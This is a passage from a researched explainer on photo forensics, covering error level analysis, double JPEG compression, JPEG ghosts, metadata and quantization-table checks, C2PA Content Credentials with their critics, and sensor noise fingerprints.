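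The scoring explains part of the failure. A program that looks for the brightest block cannot compare edges with edges, and it will pick out strong textures, a mistake the tutorial tells people to avoid. A trained person might have done better on some of the photos. But when the students looked at the maps themselves, already knowing where the edits were, they still could not see most of the copied areas.

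Hany Farid judged ELA more harshly. Wired UK interviewed him for *'Fake' World Press Photo isn't fake* (2013) after he had examined a prize-winning news photograph that Krawetz had called a composite. Farid said that ELA "doesn't give you an answer, it just gives you an image", and that it is equally likely to pass altered pictures as original and to flag original ones as altered. His main complaint was that nobody knew its error rate. He said forensic scientists have to be able to state how likely they are to be wrong. Farid gave no figures of his own for ELA. In the Amsterdam ranking, ELA at its best setting did somewhat better than the chance performance he described, but not well enough to be a reliable test of whether a picture is authentic.

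Krawetz replied in a letter that Wired UK added to the article. He compared ELA to a microscope, as his site's help pages do. He wrote that a microscope has no false-positive rate, and that any mistake in interpreting an ELA map is the viewer's.

The comparison with a microscope is fair to the arithmetic, which gives the same map every time for the same file and settings. But an analyst who diagnoses an edit from a map has an error rate, as does a doctor who diagnoses a disease through a microscope. The FotoForensics tutorial invites that diagnosis in its opening paragraph, which says that a section with a significantly different error level "likely indicates a digital modification". A blind test can measure how likely that is, and Krawetz had cited his own scores on such tests when Kaminsky asked for numbers.

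## Double compression, JPEG ghosts and shifted grids

Other methods start from a prediction of what an untouched block should look like, which ELA lacks. Rounding values to multiples of one step and then to multiples of another leaves a numerical pattern that an analyst can calculate in advance, whatever the photo shows.

### The gaps that two saves leave

Suppose a camera saves a photo with a step of 5 for one of the 64 frequencies, and an editing program later saves it with a step of 3. After the camera's save, every value is a multiple of 5. The program divides these by 3 and rounds:

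| Value after the camera's save | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 3 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 10 |
| Stored value | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The stored values 1, 4, 6 and 9 never occur, and the gaps repeat every five values. Content saved only once, with a step of 3, uses all of these values. An analyst who counts the stored values at this frequency across the whole file can see the gaps without resaving it.

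*Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (Kwon, Nam and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of the repeat as the earlier step divided by the greatest common divisor of the two steps. In its example, a picture saved at quality 70 and then at 90 has steps of 7 and 2 at one frequency, which leaves four of every seven stored values empty.

The formula also shows that the method fails when the later step is a multiple of the earlier one. With 5 followed by 10, for example, the repeat has a length of 1, so there is no pattern. Riess (2012), in *Forgery Detection through Classification of JPEG Ghosts*, lists this among the tricky cases, along with two saves at identical settings. A later step that is larger without being a multiple leaves a weak trace. With 3 followed by 5, no stored value is empty, but one in three collects three of the original whole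 numbers and the others collect six, instead of five each.

Real files are messier than this because decoding rounds the pixels too, which pushes a few values into the gaps. Some cameras and programs also round in a different direction.

### How a pasted region shows up

Suppose somebody pastes an object from an uncompressed picture into the camera's photo before the save with a step of 3. The background has been through both saves but the object through only one, so values from the object's blocks fill the gaps. A block with a stored value of 4 at this frequency almost certainly did not go through the camera's save.

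A block with a stored value of 3 could belong to either, but that value is more likely in the background, where five original numbers end up as 3, than in the object, where only three do. Bianchi and Piva (2012), in *Image Forgery Localization via Block-Grained Analysis of JPEG Artifacts*, multiply such ratios over several frequencies to get one figure per block, and these figures form a map of likelihoods. If six frequencies all had steps of 5 and 3, and all six values fell where the background's values cluster, those values would be (5/3)⁶, or about 21, times as likely under two saves as under one.

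The software needs the rounding step used in the earlier save, which the file no longer contains. It tries every plausible step and keeps the one for which a mixture of once-saved and twice-saved blocks best fits the counts. It must also estimate how the values were distributed before any rounding. Bianchi and Piva do this by decoding the picture and recomputing the frequencies on a grid moved by one pixel, which disrupts the pattern left by the old rounding.

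Whole pictures are often compressed twice, so only a difference between regions suggests a splice. The map doesn't show which region was added. In one of Bianchi and Piva's examples, a forged licence plate is the only part of a car photo without traces of two saves. In another, a pasted pyramid is the only part with such traces. Both maps also contain false alarms, in a smooth sky and in overexposed reflections on the car. Smooth areas are uninformative because most of their stored values are 0, which is common after either one save or two.

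A real difference can also be innocent. Ronfleux-Corail, Bernard and colleagues (2026) point out in *DocQT*, a study of insurance paperwork, that people legitimately highlight, annotate and watermark documents.

### JPEG ghosts

Hany Farid published a different test in 2009. The analyst resaves the picture at many JPEG qualities, subtracts each copy from the picture, and looks for a quality at which one region's difference falls to a minimum. At that quality, the region looks darker than its surroundings in the difference image. Farid called these dark regions JPEG ghosts.

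They appear because a value that a save has already rounded survives the same rounding again. Take a value that a step of 10 has turned into 40:

| Step used for the resave | 40 becomes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 9 | 36 | 4 |
| 8 | 40 | 0 |
| 7 | 42 | 2 |

The change at step 8 is zero only because 40 happens to be a multiple of 8. At the same step, the values 10, 20 and 30 change by 2, 4 and 2. Over many values, only a step of 10 or one of its divisors leaves them all unchanged, so the analyst adds up the changes over a patch of the picture.

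ELA uses one JPEG quality and compares regions with each other, so texture interferes with the comparison. The JPEG ghost method compares each region with recompressed versions of itself at several qualities. Texture makes the differences larger at most qualities but does not change the quality at which they are smallest.

The trace survives if the finished composite is saved with a finer step. A save with a step of 3 turns the 40 into 39, which changes by 1 when resaved at step 10 and by 3 at steps 9 and 7. A save with a step of 15 turns the 40 into 45, which changes by 5 when resaved at step 10 and not at all at step 15, so the minimum at step 10 disappears. The method therefore works only when the pasted region was originally saved at a lower quality than the finished composite.

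Riess describes JPEG ghosts as simple to explain and implement, but says an analyst has to browse hundreds of images by hand. If the region's old blocks no longer line up with the picture's, the search has to cover 64 possible alignments at each quality, so testing ten qualities produces 640 maps. Riess's own work automated the search.

A recent experiment suggests how much the extra qualities help. Mandala (2026), in *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis*, trained a classifier on measurements from ELA maps of 9,501 JPEGs, 2,064 of them altered. The classifier's AUC was 0.806 with maps at one quality and 0.986 with maps at seven. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered picture gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen untouched one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

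The second figure probably overstates how well the method works. The pictures came from CASIA v2, a widely used test collection. Mandala used only the collection's JPEGs, because 60 percent of the altered pictures are TIFF files and none of the untouched ones are, so file type alone gives an AUC of 0.80. But Kwon and colleagues counted 50 quantization tables among the untouched JPEGs and only 7 among the altered ones. A classifier that measures how pictures respond to resaving could partly be detecting how the collection's makers saved their files. When Mandala tested the trained classifier on spliced pictures from another collection, the AUC fell to 0.708.

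### Shifted grids

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, starting from the top left corner. An object cut from one JPEG and pasted into another keeps traces of its old block grid. Only one of the 64 possible offsets between the two grids lines them up, so an object pasted at a random position has a 63 in 64 chance of being misaligned.

Misalignment hides the gaps because each new block mixes pixels from up to four old ones. To find the old grid, the software decodes the picture and recomputes the frequency values at each of the other 63 grid positions. At the correct position, the values cluster around multiples of the old quantization step.

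The last save blurs these bunches. In Bianchi and Piva's model, which ignores the smaller error from rounding pixels, the blur has a standard deviation of about 0.29 times the last step. If the old step was 10 and the last one 3, the bunches are 10 apart and the blur is 0.9, so they stand out. If the old step was 3 and the last one 10, the bunches are 3 apart and the blur is 2.9, so they can't be seen.

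Cropping also shifts the grid. If someone trims three rows from the top of a photo and saves it again, the old blocks are out of line with the new ones across the whole image, which is evidence of a crop. To detect a splice from the grid, an analyst needs to find a region whose old blocks don't line up with the old blocks around it.

### Accuracy in controlled tests

Bianchi and Piva tested both versions of their method on 100 uncompressed photographs from three cameras, cut to 1024 by 1024 pixels. They saved each at a quality between 50 and 95, restored part of it from the uncompressed original, and saved the whole picture again at a quality between 50 and 100. The AUC here measures how well the map separates twice-saved blocks from the rest. With half of each picture saved twice, the results were:

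| Earlier quality | Last quality | AUC, grids aligned | AUC, grids shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| 60 | 70 | 0.949 | 0.790 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.501 | 0.526 |
| 70 | 60 | 0.810 | 0.498 |
| 90 | 60 | 0.515 | 0.498 |

The method is nearly perfect when the last save is clearly finer than the earlier one, and no better than chance when both saves use identical settings. When the last save is coarser, some evidence survives, but only if the two JPEG grids align.

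The shifted-grid method is much less reliable on small regions. When the twice-saved area was a square of 256 by 256 pixels (1,024 blocks), the method worked only if the last quality was above 90. For pictures saved at quality 50 and then 90, it picked the wrong grid position 65 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent when half the picture (8,192 blocks) had been saved twice. A small pasted object usually has a shifted grid, so the most common kind of splice is also the hardest for this method to detect. On aligned grids, using the small square reduced accuracy only slightly.

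Barni, Bondi and colleagues (2017) note in *Aligned and Non-Aligned Double JPEG Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks* that earlier techniques based on counting stored values also needed large regions, about 256 by 256 pixels for good accuracy, and were much less accurate on smaller ones.

### Learned detectors

Kwon and colleagues' CAT-Net is a neural network that looks for these patterns without a hand-written model. One half takes the pixels, and the other takes the stored frequency values and the quantization table. The researchers first trained the second half to tell pictures saved once from pictures saved twice, using about a million JPEGs made with 1,120 quantization tables, some taken from files people had submitted to a forensic website. It was right 93.9 percent of the time. Standard networks given only the pixels failed to learn the difference from the same pictures and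 classified them all as saved once.

The researchers then tested CAT-Net on six collections of altered pictures that it had not been trained on. They used a lenient F1 score, which accepts a map that marks the background instead of the object, because it is sometimes unclear which of two regions was added. On GRIP, a collection of pictures with copied-and-moved objects, CAT-Net scored 0.76 and the best of ten rival methods scored 0.11. Without the preliminary training on double compression, CAT-Net scored 0.25.

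On another copy-and-move collection, CoMoFoD, CAT-Net scored 0.14. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an initial JPEG save, since CoMoFoD's source pictures were uncompressed. Mandala's classifier also failed there, with an AUC of 0.499, but Mandala's explanation is that copying within one picture keeps the compression uniform. The GRIP result counts against that as a general rule. A copied patch usually ends up out of line with the surrounding JPEG grid, which breaks the compression pattern if the photo was saved as a JPEG before the edit.

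More recent networks are still sensitive to how a file was last saved. Ronfleux-Corail and colleagues tested FFDN, a network that finds altered text and also reads the quantization table. On the main test set of DocTamper, a collection of altered documents, it scored an F1 of 0.93 on the files as supplied and 0.63 after one more save at a random quality between 30 and 100. The researchers, two of whom work for the French insurer MAIF, also collected 859 different tables from the company's files. Public document collections contain between one and six. FFDN scored 0.71 on files resaved with the insurer's tables, and 0.85 after it was trained on those tables.

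The same training reduced false marks on genuine MAIF documents roughly two- to fourfold under matching resave conditions. The study's figure of nearly tenfold compares results under different resave conditions. On documents altered by hand, no network in the study scored above 0.08. The researchers suspect that careful manual editing leaves few of the traces that networks learn from automatically made forgeries. If so, more varied compression in training will not help.

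### What uploading does

Social platforms do almost everything that breaks these methods. According to *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025), a typical platform converts an uploaded picture's format, resizes it, enhances it and compresses it as a JPEG, at a quality that depends on how fast the picture must be transmitted.

Resizing does the most damage to the grid. If a platform shrinks a photo from 4,000 pixels wide to 2,048, each old 8-pixel block becomes about 4.1 pixels wide, and no shift can line the old grid up with the new one. Bianchi and Piva warn that their method is not valid for pictures resized between the two saves. Platforms do not resize every picture, though. *TrueFake* (2025), which sent 60,000 pictures through each of Facebook, X and Telegram, found that X neither resized nor compressed pictures of up to 768 by 768 pixels. A small picture downloaded from X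 may therefore keep traces that a large one has lost.

Detectors fare very differently from one platform to another. *CBDiff* (2025) reports F1 scores for altered pictures from the CASIA v1 collection after an upload:

| Detector | After Facebook | After WeChat |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.633 | 0.139 |
| TruFor | 0.672 | 0.569 |
| CBDiff | 0.767 | 0.683 |

CAT-Net's scores drop most, as expected of a network that relies on compression history. TruFor, which combines the picture with a learned noise pattern, loses much less. On Columbia, a collection of spliced images with no earlier JPEG save, CAT-Net still scored 0.848 after WeChat. Kwon and colleagues attribute its success on that collection to the half of the network that processes pixels. WeChat seems to have destroyed the compression evidence but left much of the other evidence intact. Kwon and colleagues had tested CAT-Net with one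 extra JPEG save and found that it beat other networks by F1 in 16 of 24 settings. Its own scores could still have dropped a lot in that test.

One upload is also a milder test than the repeated copying that viral pictures go through. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) traced 162 viral pictures across the web and found 9,646 near-copies, about 60 for each, in JPEG, WebP and PNG. It imitated this spread by putting pictures through up to five rounds of random cropping, resizing and compression. In a similar test, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) sent 20,000 pictures through two to six transmissions on eight platforms, including WhatsApp, Instagram and Tinder.

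Pictures also often spread as screenshots, which start a new compression history. FotoForensics warns that a browser usually scales a picture to fit the page, so a screenshot records the scaled pixels, and analysis is more likely to reveal the screenshot software than any edit in the source. An even map from a screenshot is therefore not evidence that the original was unedited.

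## Metadata and file structure

Besides its pixels, a photo file contains metadata and an internal layout that reflects the program that wrote it. Analysts can read both in seconds. They look for metadata inconsistencies, which are conflicts between the metadata and the file's actual properties. If the metadata names a Canon camera but the file has quantization tables that only Photoshop uses, Photoshop wrote the file after the camera did.

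### Checks on the metadata

Cameras write most of their metadata in a standard format, EXIF (Exchangeable Image File Format), with fields for the camera model, capture time, exposure, picture dimensions and GPS position. Some fields overlap, so analysts can check them against each other. For example, GPS satellites supply universal time, while the camera's own clock normally shows local time. If the capture time is 14:05 and the GPS time is 12:05, the two-hour difference fits Madrid in summer but not Tokyo, which is nine hours ahead of universal time. GPS coordinates in Tokyo would therefore conflict with the recorded times, but the cause could be either a forger who changed the location or a traveller who forgot to reset the camera's clock.

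Some metadata conflicts come from the camera itself. Krawetz's 2008 paper includes the metadata of a photo from an HP PhotoSmart 618, which lists an exposure time of 1/125 second but a shutter speed of 1/128, and an aperture of both f/3.7 and f/4.0. These differences come from rounding, though they could be mistaken for tampering. EXIF has two fields for each setting, one for the plain number and one for its position on a logarithmic scale, where each whole step doubles or halves the light. On that scale, 1/125 second is 6.97 and f/3.7 is 3.78. The camera evidently rounded them to 7 and 4, which convert back to 1/128 and f/4.0. An analyst needs to know what a camera model normally writes before calling a difference suspicious.

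Editing programs add their own records. Krawetz wrote in 2008 that Photoshop kept the camera's metadata and did not update it to reflect changes. Later versions can add a history in XMP, a metadata format that Adobe developed, with the date and software of each save or conversion. The entries normally don't show what somebody changed in the image. Krawetz's reading of such a history was part of the dispute over Paul Hansen's prize-winning news photograph.

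Most cameras also store a small preview of the photo, typically 160 by 120 pixels. If a program edits the main picture but copies the EXIF data unchanged, the old preview stays in the file and may show a person or a margin missing from the main picture. Comparing the two can reveal the earlier content, whereas most metadata checks only reveal that someone saved the file again. Small differences are normal. A camera that takes 3:2 photos has to add black bars to fit them into a 4:3 preview, and rotating a photo can leave its preview on its side. A matching preview proves little, because editing software can write a new one whenever it saves the file.

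JPEG files can also contain plain-text comments, which sometimes remain after somebody has stripped the other metadata. Wagner (2017), who developed the browser-based ELA tool on 29a.ch, reports that pictures from Wikipedia contain a link to their source page, that Photoshop 4.0 left its name, and that gd, a code library many websites use, writes its version and the quality setting. If a comment gives a quality of 90 but the file's quantization tables correspond to 75, another program probably saved the file later and copied the comment.

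### Quantization tables and the claimed camera

An encoder could compute the best quantization table for each photo, but Krawetz estimated in 2008 that this would add about twenty seconds to every save. Manufacturers therefore built fixed tables into their cameras, usually one set for each quality setting. Different manufacturers chose different tables, so an analyst can compare the tables in a file with those in reference photos from the camera named in the metadata. Broyles and Vorder Bruegge of the FBI presented this comparison as part of authentication work in *Utility of Quantization Tables for Digital Image Authentication* (2010). Amped Software (2020), which makes the forensic program Amped Authenticate, also recommends using the tables to check the camera model given in the EXIF data.

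Comparing JPEG quantization tables is better for ruling out a camera than for identifying one. Among 204 digital cameras from the mid-2000s, each set to its highest quality, 62 had a table that none of the others used. The rest shared theirs with 1 to 27 other cameras, mostly from the same manufacturer. A matching table therefore means the photograph could have come from the camera named in its metadata, but often from several others too.

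Exclusion can also fail because, according to another 2020 article by Amped Software, some cameras adapt their tables to each picture. A table that appears in none of such a camera's reference photos may still be the camera's own.

If the tables match no known camera or program, an analyst can estimate which quality setting would give similar steps. Krawetz's method starts with the average step in each table, leaving out the first value, which controls the block's overall brightness. In his example the averages are 11.63 for the brightness table and 17.57 for the colour table. The colour table counts twice because it serves both colour channels:

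average step = (11.63 + 17.57 + 17.57) ÷ 3 = 15.59

correction = 2 × (17.57 − 11.63) × 0.49 = 5.82

estimated quality = 100 − 15.59 + 5.82 = 90.23

The file had been saved at 90 percent quality. Krawetz derived the factor of 0.49 from the formula for converting colours, but the method works mainly because it happens to fit the example tables in the JPEG standard. At quality 50, those tables have averages of about 58.3 and 87.1, and the method returns 50.7. Between 50 and 100, the quantization steps in the tables shrink in proportion as the setting rises, so the estimate stays close to the setting. Below 50, the standard scaling rule changes and the estimate becomes inaccurate. At quality 25, the steps are twice as large as at 50, and the method returns about 1.5.

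*JPEG quality estimation using simple least squares matching of quantization tables* (2024) describes a more general approach, which is to generate the standard tables for all 100 quality settings and pick the ones closest to the file's tables. This approach also measures how far the file's tables are from any standard ones.

JPEG quality estimates are less reliable for Photoshop files because Adobe normally uses its own quantization tables. A conversion table on FotoForensics puts Photoshop's web setting of "80" at about 93 percent, while Krawetz's formula gave 91. For Photoshop's "High" setting of 8, the 2008 paper gives 89 percent and FotoForensics gives 86. FotoForensics also lists setting 6 as 82 percent and setting 7 as only 79, so a higher number in Photoshop doesn't always mean finer quantization steps. An analyst can say with some confidence that a file has Photoshop's tables, but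 a quality percentage for that file is only a rough comparison.

The estimate also describes only the last save. A picture saved at quality 50 and then at 95 is estimated at 95, even if it looks bad. FotoForensics makes its estimate without using the metadata, so analysts can compare the result with any quality value in the metadata. If the two differ, the metadata probably dates from an earlier save.

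### What analysts can infer

A file's metadata may name a Nikon camera while its quantization tables are Photoshop's. This conflict shows that a program rewrote the file, but not whether anyone falsified the content. Photoshop copies the camera's metadata into the file it saves, so cropping a picture and pasting in a person leave the same conflict. A Photoshop tag is also inconclusive, because photographers use the program every day. To find out whether the content was falsified, the analyst needs evidence from the pixels, the scene or an earlier copy.

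Missing metadata is even weaker evidence. Social platforms routinely remove metadata, and screenshots don't preserve it. Its absence is significant only when the file's claimed history should have preserved it, for example when an insurance customer says they copied a photo directly from a phone.

Consistent metadata doesn't prove that a photograph is authentic either, because EXIF has no protection against changes. A careful forger can pass a metadata check by writing plausible values into an edited file or copying them from a genuine one. In 2008 Krawetz thought deliberately false camera data was unlikely and considered bad default settings a more common problem. By 2024 he was more concerned with deliberate fraud. His talk *Authenticity from the attacker's perspective*, for the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, describes how attackers can alter, remove or replace metadata.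 Metadata checks still catch careless forgers and people who never tried to hide anything.

### Labels from AI tools

Many AI generators now label their pictures, usually with a "digital source type" field set to trainedAlgorithmicMedia, often next to the generator's name. Krawetz's *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates*, a July 2024 post on the Hacker Factor Blog, showed a picture of a dog with two signed records, one from OpenAI's generator DALL-E and one from ChatGPT. Both used the standard for signed metadata from C2PA, an industry coalition. Pictures from Adobe's and Microsoft's generators had signed records too.

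Many image generators attach no such label. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 38 percent of image generators had adequate watermarking and 18 percent used these signed labels. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make AI output detectable, which they can do with either a watermark or signed metadata (Goedecke, *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, blog post, July 2026). The rules also cover text, and according to Masnick (2026) they forced Anthropic to watermark its models' text.

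Phone editing tools treat AI edits differently from ordinary ones. On Google's Pixel 10, the Google Photos app follows these rules, as Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe them:

| Picture before the edit | After an AI edit | After an ordinary edit |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG with signed metadata | New signed record | New signed record |
| Any picture without it | New signed record | None |

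An ordinary edit to an unlabelled photo adds no signed record. An AI label is fairly good evidence that AI was used, since few people have a reason to add a false one unless they want to discredit a genuine photograph.

Metadata labels often disappear when people share a picture. Goedecke reports that a picture sent as a Facebook message loses its signed metadata. Keeping it would cost platforms money, because it adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file.

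Invisible watermarks last longer than metadata because they are part of the pixels. Nemecek and colleagues used Pixel Seal, a watermarking program from Meta, to put a 256-bit code into 500 generated pictures. They compressed the pictures, cropped them, or shrank, compressed and enlarged them to imitate a screenshot on social media. They counted the watermark as present if at least 193 bits, just over three quarters, were correct. Chance alone would give about 128, with a standard deviation of 8. Their procedure classified all 1,500 processed pictures correctly.

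These were everyday changes, however, and other researchers have shown that a determined attacker can remove many watermarks. A missing watermark doesn't show that a camera took the picture.

### What Content Credentials sign

Nobody can tell from ordinary metadata who wrote a field or whether somebody changed it later. Content Credentials add a digital signature. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the specification. According to Goldman (2025), its backers include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta.

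C2PA (2025), in a reply to its critics, describes the three parts of a credential:

1. Assertions are statements about the picture. One must list actions, such as "created" or "edited". Another must contain a hash, a short number computed from the file's bytes that changes if those bytes change.
2. The claim ties the assertions to the signer.
3. The signature protects the claim. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

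A credential can also include records of the picture's sources, such as the original photo, a pasted-in component, or the prompt for an AI generator. Some tools display a thumbnail of the picture as it was at signing. Like the EXIF preview, the thumbnail lets people compare versions, but the signature makes it harder to replace unnoticed.

Software also needs to identify the key's owner. A certificate links the key to a name, and a certificate authority vouches for that link with its own signature. Web browsers use the same system to check that a bank's website is genuine. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts.

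If the signature is valid and the signer's certificate leads to that list, then whoever controlled the key signed these assertions, and nobody has since changed the bytes that the hash covers. The assertions can still be false. C2PA states that Content Credentials show only whether the recorded history is well-formed, free of tampering and from a trusted signer, not whether it is true.

Resaving a picture changes its bytes and breaks the link to the credential. C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the credential online and find it again through a watermark or a fingerprint computed from the picture's appearance. Fingerprints also match similar pictures, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result. The remedy is optional and works only if somebody stored the copy.

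### Google's design for the Pixel 10

The Pixel 10 was the first Pixel series to attach Content Credentials to every JPEG photo from the phone's own camera app. Lynch and Hanna, writing for Google, describe the process:

1. A security chip in the phone, the Titan M2, generates a private key and stores it where other software cannot easily extract it.
2. The phone sends Google's certificate authority evidence that it is a genuine device, that it started up securely, that its software is reasonably current, and that the request comes from the real camera app.
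3. The authority checks this evidence and issues a certificate for the key.
4. The app signs one photo with the key and never uses that key again.
5. The phone adds a signed timestamp.

This earned the camera app Assurance Level 2, the highest rating that C2PA's certification scheme defined at the time. The rating covers how well a product protects its keys and software, and does not assess the pictures themselves. Google acknowledges that the security depends on the phone having current security patches.

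Because certificates expire, a timestamp is needed to show that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. Phones normally get timestamps from a server, but the Pixel can issue its own from a clock that its user cannot reset. The clock synchronizes when the phone is online and keeps running offline until the phone is switched off.

Google uses a new certificate for each photo to protect privacy. If one person's photos all had the same public key, anyone could connect a photo posted anonymously with one posted under that person's real name. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, agrees that the design prevents people who check two photos from linking them to one signer, but notes that it requires more infrastructure. Google's own servers still issue all the certificates. The phone authenticates to them without a user account, and Google promises not to log IP addresses,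 though outsiders have to take that promise on trust.

The app signs the photo after the phone has finished processing it, including any blending of frames. Apple's Reference Image, announced in September 2026 with the iPhone 18 Pro, signs the image earlier. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the camera sensor restarts in a special mode and signs the pixel data immediately after capture. This signature is better evidence of what the sensor recorded, but users have to turn the feature on. Neither signature shows whether the scene was genuine, so a photo of a printed fake gets a valid signature on either phone.

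### Krawetz's objections and the replies

*C2PA and Untrusted Certificates* criticizes C2PA, starting with a forged, AI-generated picture of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, for which Krawetz had written a false story. The official tools reported no problems and credited an Adobe stock photo by "Deng Xiaoping". Krawetz blamed the certificates. FotoForensics had received more than 2,500 pictures with C2PA signatures, and according to Krawetz none of their certificates led to the list of authorities that web browsers trust. Anyone could create a certificate in somebody else's name, and people who checked a picture had no independent way to detect this.

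C2PA replies that it uses its own list on purpose, because certifying cameras and editing programs is a different task from certifying websites, and that PDF signatures have relied on the same kind of certificate since 2000. The official list opened in mid-2025, a year after the post. When Goedecke checked one of Krawetz's forgeries in 2026, the software flagged the signer as untrusted. Goedecke concluded that Krawetz had been right at the time and that the list had since solved the problem. That seems fair for certificates that forgers make themselves, but not for cases where a trusted signer loses control of a key.

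In 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI-generated image, and in November Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues checked the image months later for *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) and found that Adobe's tool still reported the signature as valid, while another certified tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool reported the revocation.

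C2PA's specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional because the only method it allows, asking the certificate authority about one certificate, can reveal which picture somebody is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer a downloadable list of all revoked certificates, which avoids this problem, but the specification forbids it. C2PA recommends that signers attach proof of the certificate's status when they sign, but that proof cannot show a later revocation like Nikon's.

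The team, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and Krawetz's company, also found weaknesses that do not require a stolen key:

- An attacker can replace the timestamp unnoticed, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.
- Signatures can expire. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.
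- The specification lets signers leave parts of a file out of the hash so that people can remove private data later. The Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the GPS position. The researchers changed the position in a signed photo, and a certified tool displayed the false location without a warning.

The GPS example matters most for misattributed photographs, since it affects a field that people would consult to learn where a picture was taken.

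Tools also differ in what they display. Tim Bray, a software developer, compared two browser extensions in *More C2PA* (2025), and only one showed a thumbnail of the picture as it looked when it was signed. Errors in the tools can be more serious. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (November 2026) reported corrections to an add-on for the website software Drupal and warned that a signed file can get the wrong verdict if the checking software misses a problem.

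C2PA created its certification scheme to prevent such errors. Companies sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that their products follow the specification. Golaszewski and colleagues examined an early version of the scheme and object that it certifies products without a technical review. SoftwareSeni's trade article *C2PA Adoption in 2026* calls certified products "independently verified", which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

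Krawetz's most basic objection is that somebody can validly sign a false statement. His 2024 post describes Microsoft's service signing a picture that already contained a forged Nikon credential. Nemecek and colleagues tested a related weakness, which is that the specification does not require signers to disclose AI generation. They signed AI-generated pictures as ordinary edits, and the signatures were valid even though a watermark in the pixels identified the pictures as AI-generated. They used their own certificate, which is not on C2PA's list, so the experiment does not show that a listed company would sign such a record. Software should still compare the credential with the watermark, which is easy to do and caught every contradiction in their test.

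C2PA and its critics largely agree on the facts about false statements. C2PA says it does not judge truth, but Golaszewski and colleagues complain that advertising and public statements have suggested that it does. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since C2PA represents companies that sell the tools and Krawetz has developed an alternative.

### SEAL

Krawetz's alternative is SEAL, the Secure Evidence Attribution Label. His implementation, *SEAL C*, generates a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a DNS record. DNS is the internet's directory of domain names, and the owner of a domain can add short texts to its entry. To check a signed picture, software looks up the public key under the signer's domain, without needing a certificate authority or trust list.

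A valid SEAL signature shows that somebody with the key for, say, a newspaper's domain signed the file and that nobody has changed the signed part since. Most people can judge a domain name more easily than an unfamiliar company named in a certificate. But a forger can register a similar-looking domain, and if the owner lets the domain lapse or deletes the record, people can no longer check the signature in the usual way. SEAL is designed for attribution and does not provide evidence that a camera sensor recorded the picture, which the Pixel's hardware checks are meant to provide.

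The two approaches are more similar than the dispute makes them seem. Paquin proposes that C2PA signers could publish their certificates on their own websites, so that people could check whether a particular domain's owner signed a picture.

### Content Credentials in late 2026

Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until it requires revocation checks and protects timestamps and whole files. In July 2026 the official trust list contained 26 certificates.

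Few photographs have credentials. Goedecke estimated from FotoForensics' figures that about 600 of the 900,000 pictures the site processes each year are signed, and nearly all of those are AI-generated. He argued that signing only AI pictures is pointless because anyone can remove the signature. He thinks signing becomes useful when every camera signs by default and every platform preserves the signature, so that an unsigned photo is rare and suspicious.

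Apple's feature brings signing to another major phone maker, although not by default. Gregory (2026) welcomed it in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* He works for the human rights organization WITNESS, which began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (Nobuyoshi Kodera, 2026), a Japanese article about AI disinformation in Ukraine, also describes C2PA's purpose shifting from exposing fakes to proving that real footage is real.

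Credentials create a difficulty for people who need to stay anonymous. The World Privacy Forum warned in a 2025 review that the absence of credentials can count against a picture. Masnick describes a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to leak footage of corporate wrongdoing, but the editing software has asked for the filmmaker's name, email address and country. Goedecke thinks that whistleblowers already remove metadata and would benefit from a way to rebut accusations of AI fakery. However, removing the credentials to protect the filmmaker's identity would also discard the signed evidence that the footage is genuine.

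## Sensor noise, resampling and copied regions

A photo still carries traces of its camera after its metadata is removed. Silicon wafers and manufacturing are never perfectly even, so each photodiode in a camera's sensor responds to light a little more or less strongly than its neighbours. These differences stay the same from picture to picture and form a faint pattern called the sensor fingerprint, or photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). Analysts use it to link a picture to a particular camera and to find regions that the camera did not record.

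### Estimating the pattern

Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, gives the standard model:

recorded value = scene + scene × pattern + other noise

A pixel with a pattern value of +0.01 is 1 percent too sensitive, so it records 101 instead of 100, and 202 instead of 200. Because the error grows with brightness, the pattern almost vanishes in very dark areas. It is also missing from overexposed areas, where every pixel records the maximum.

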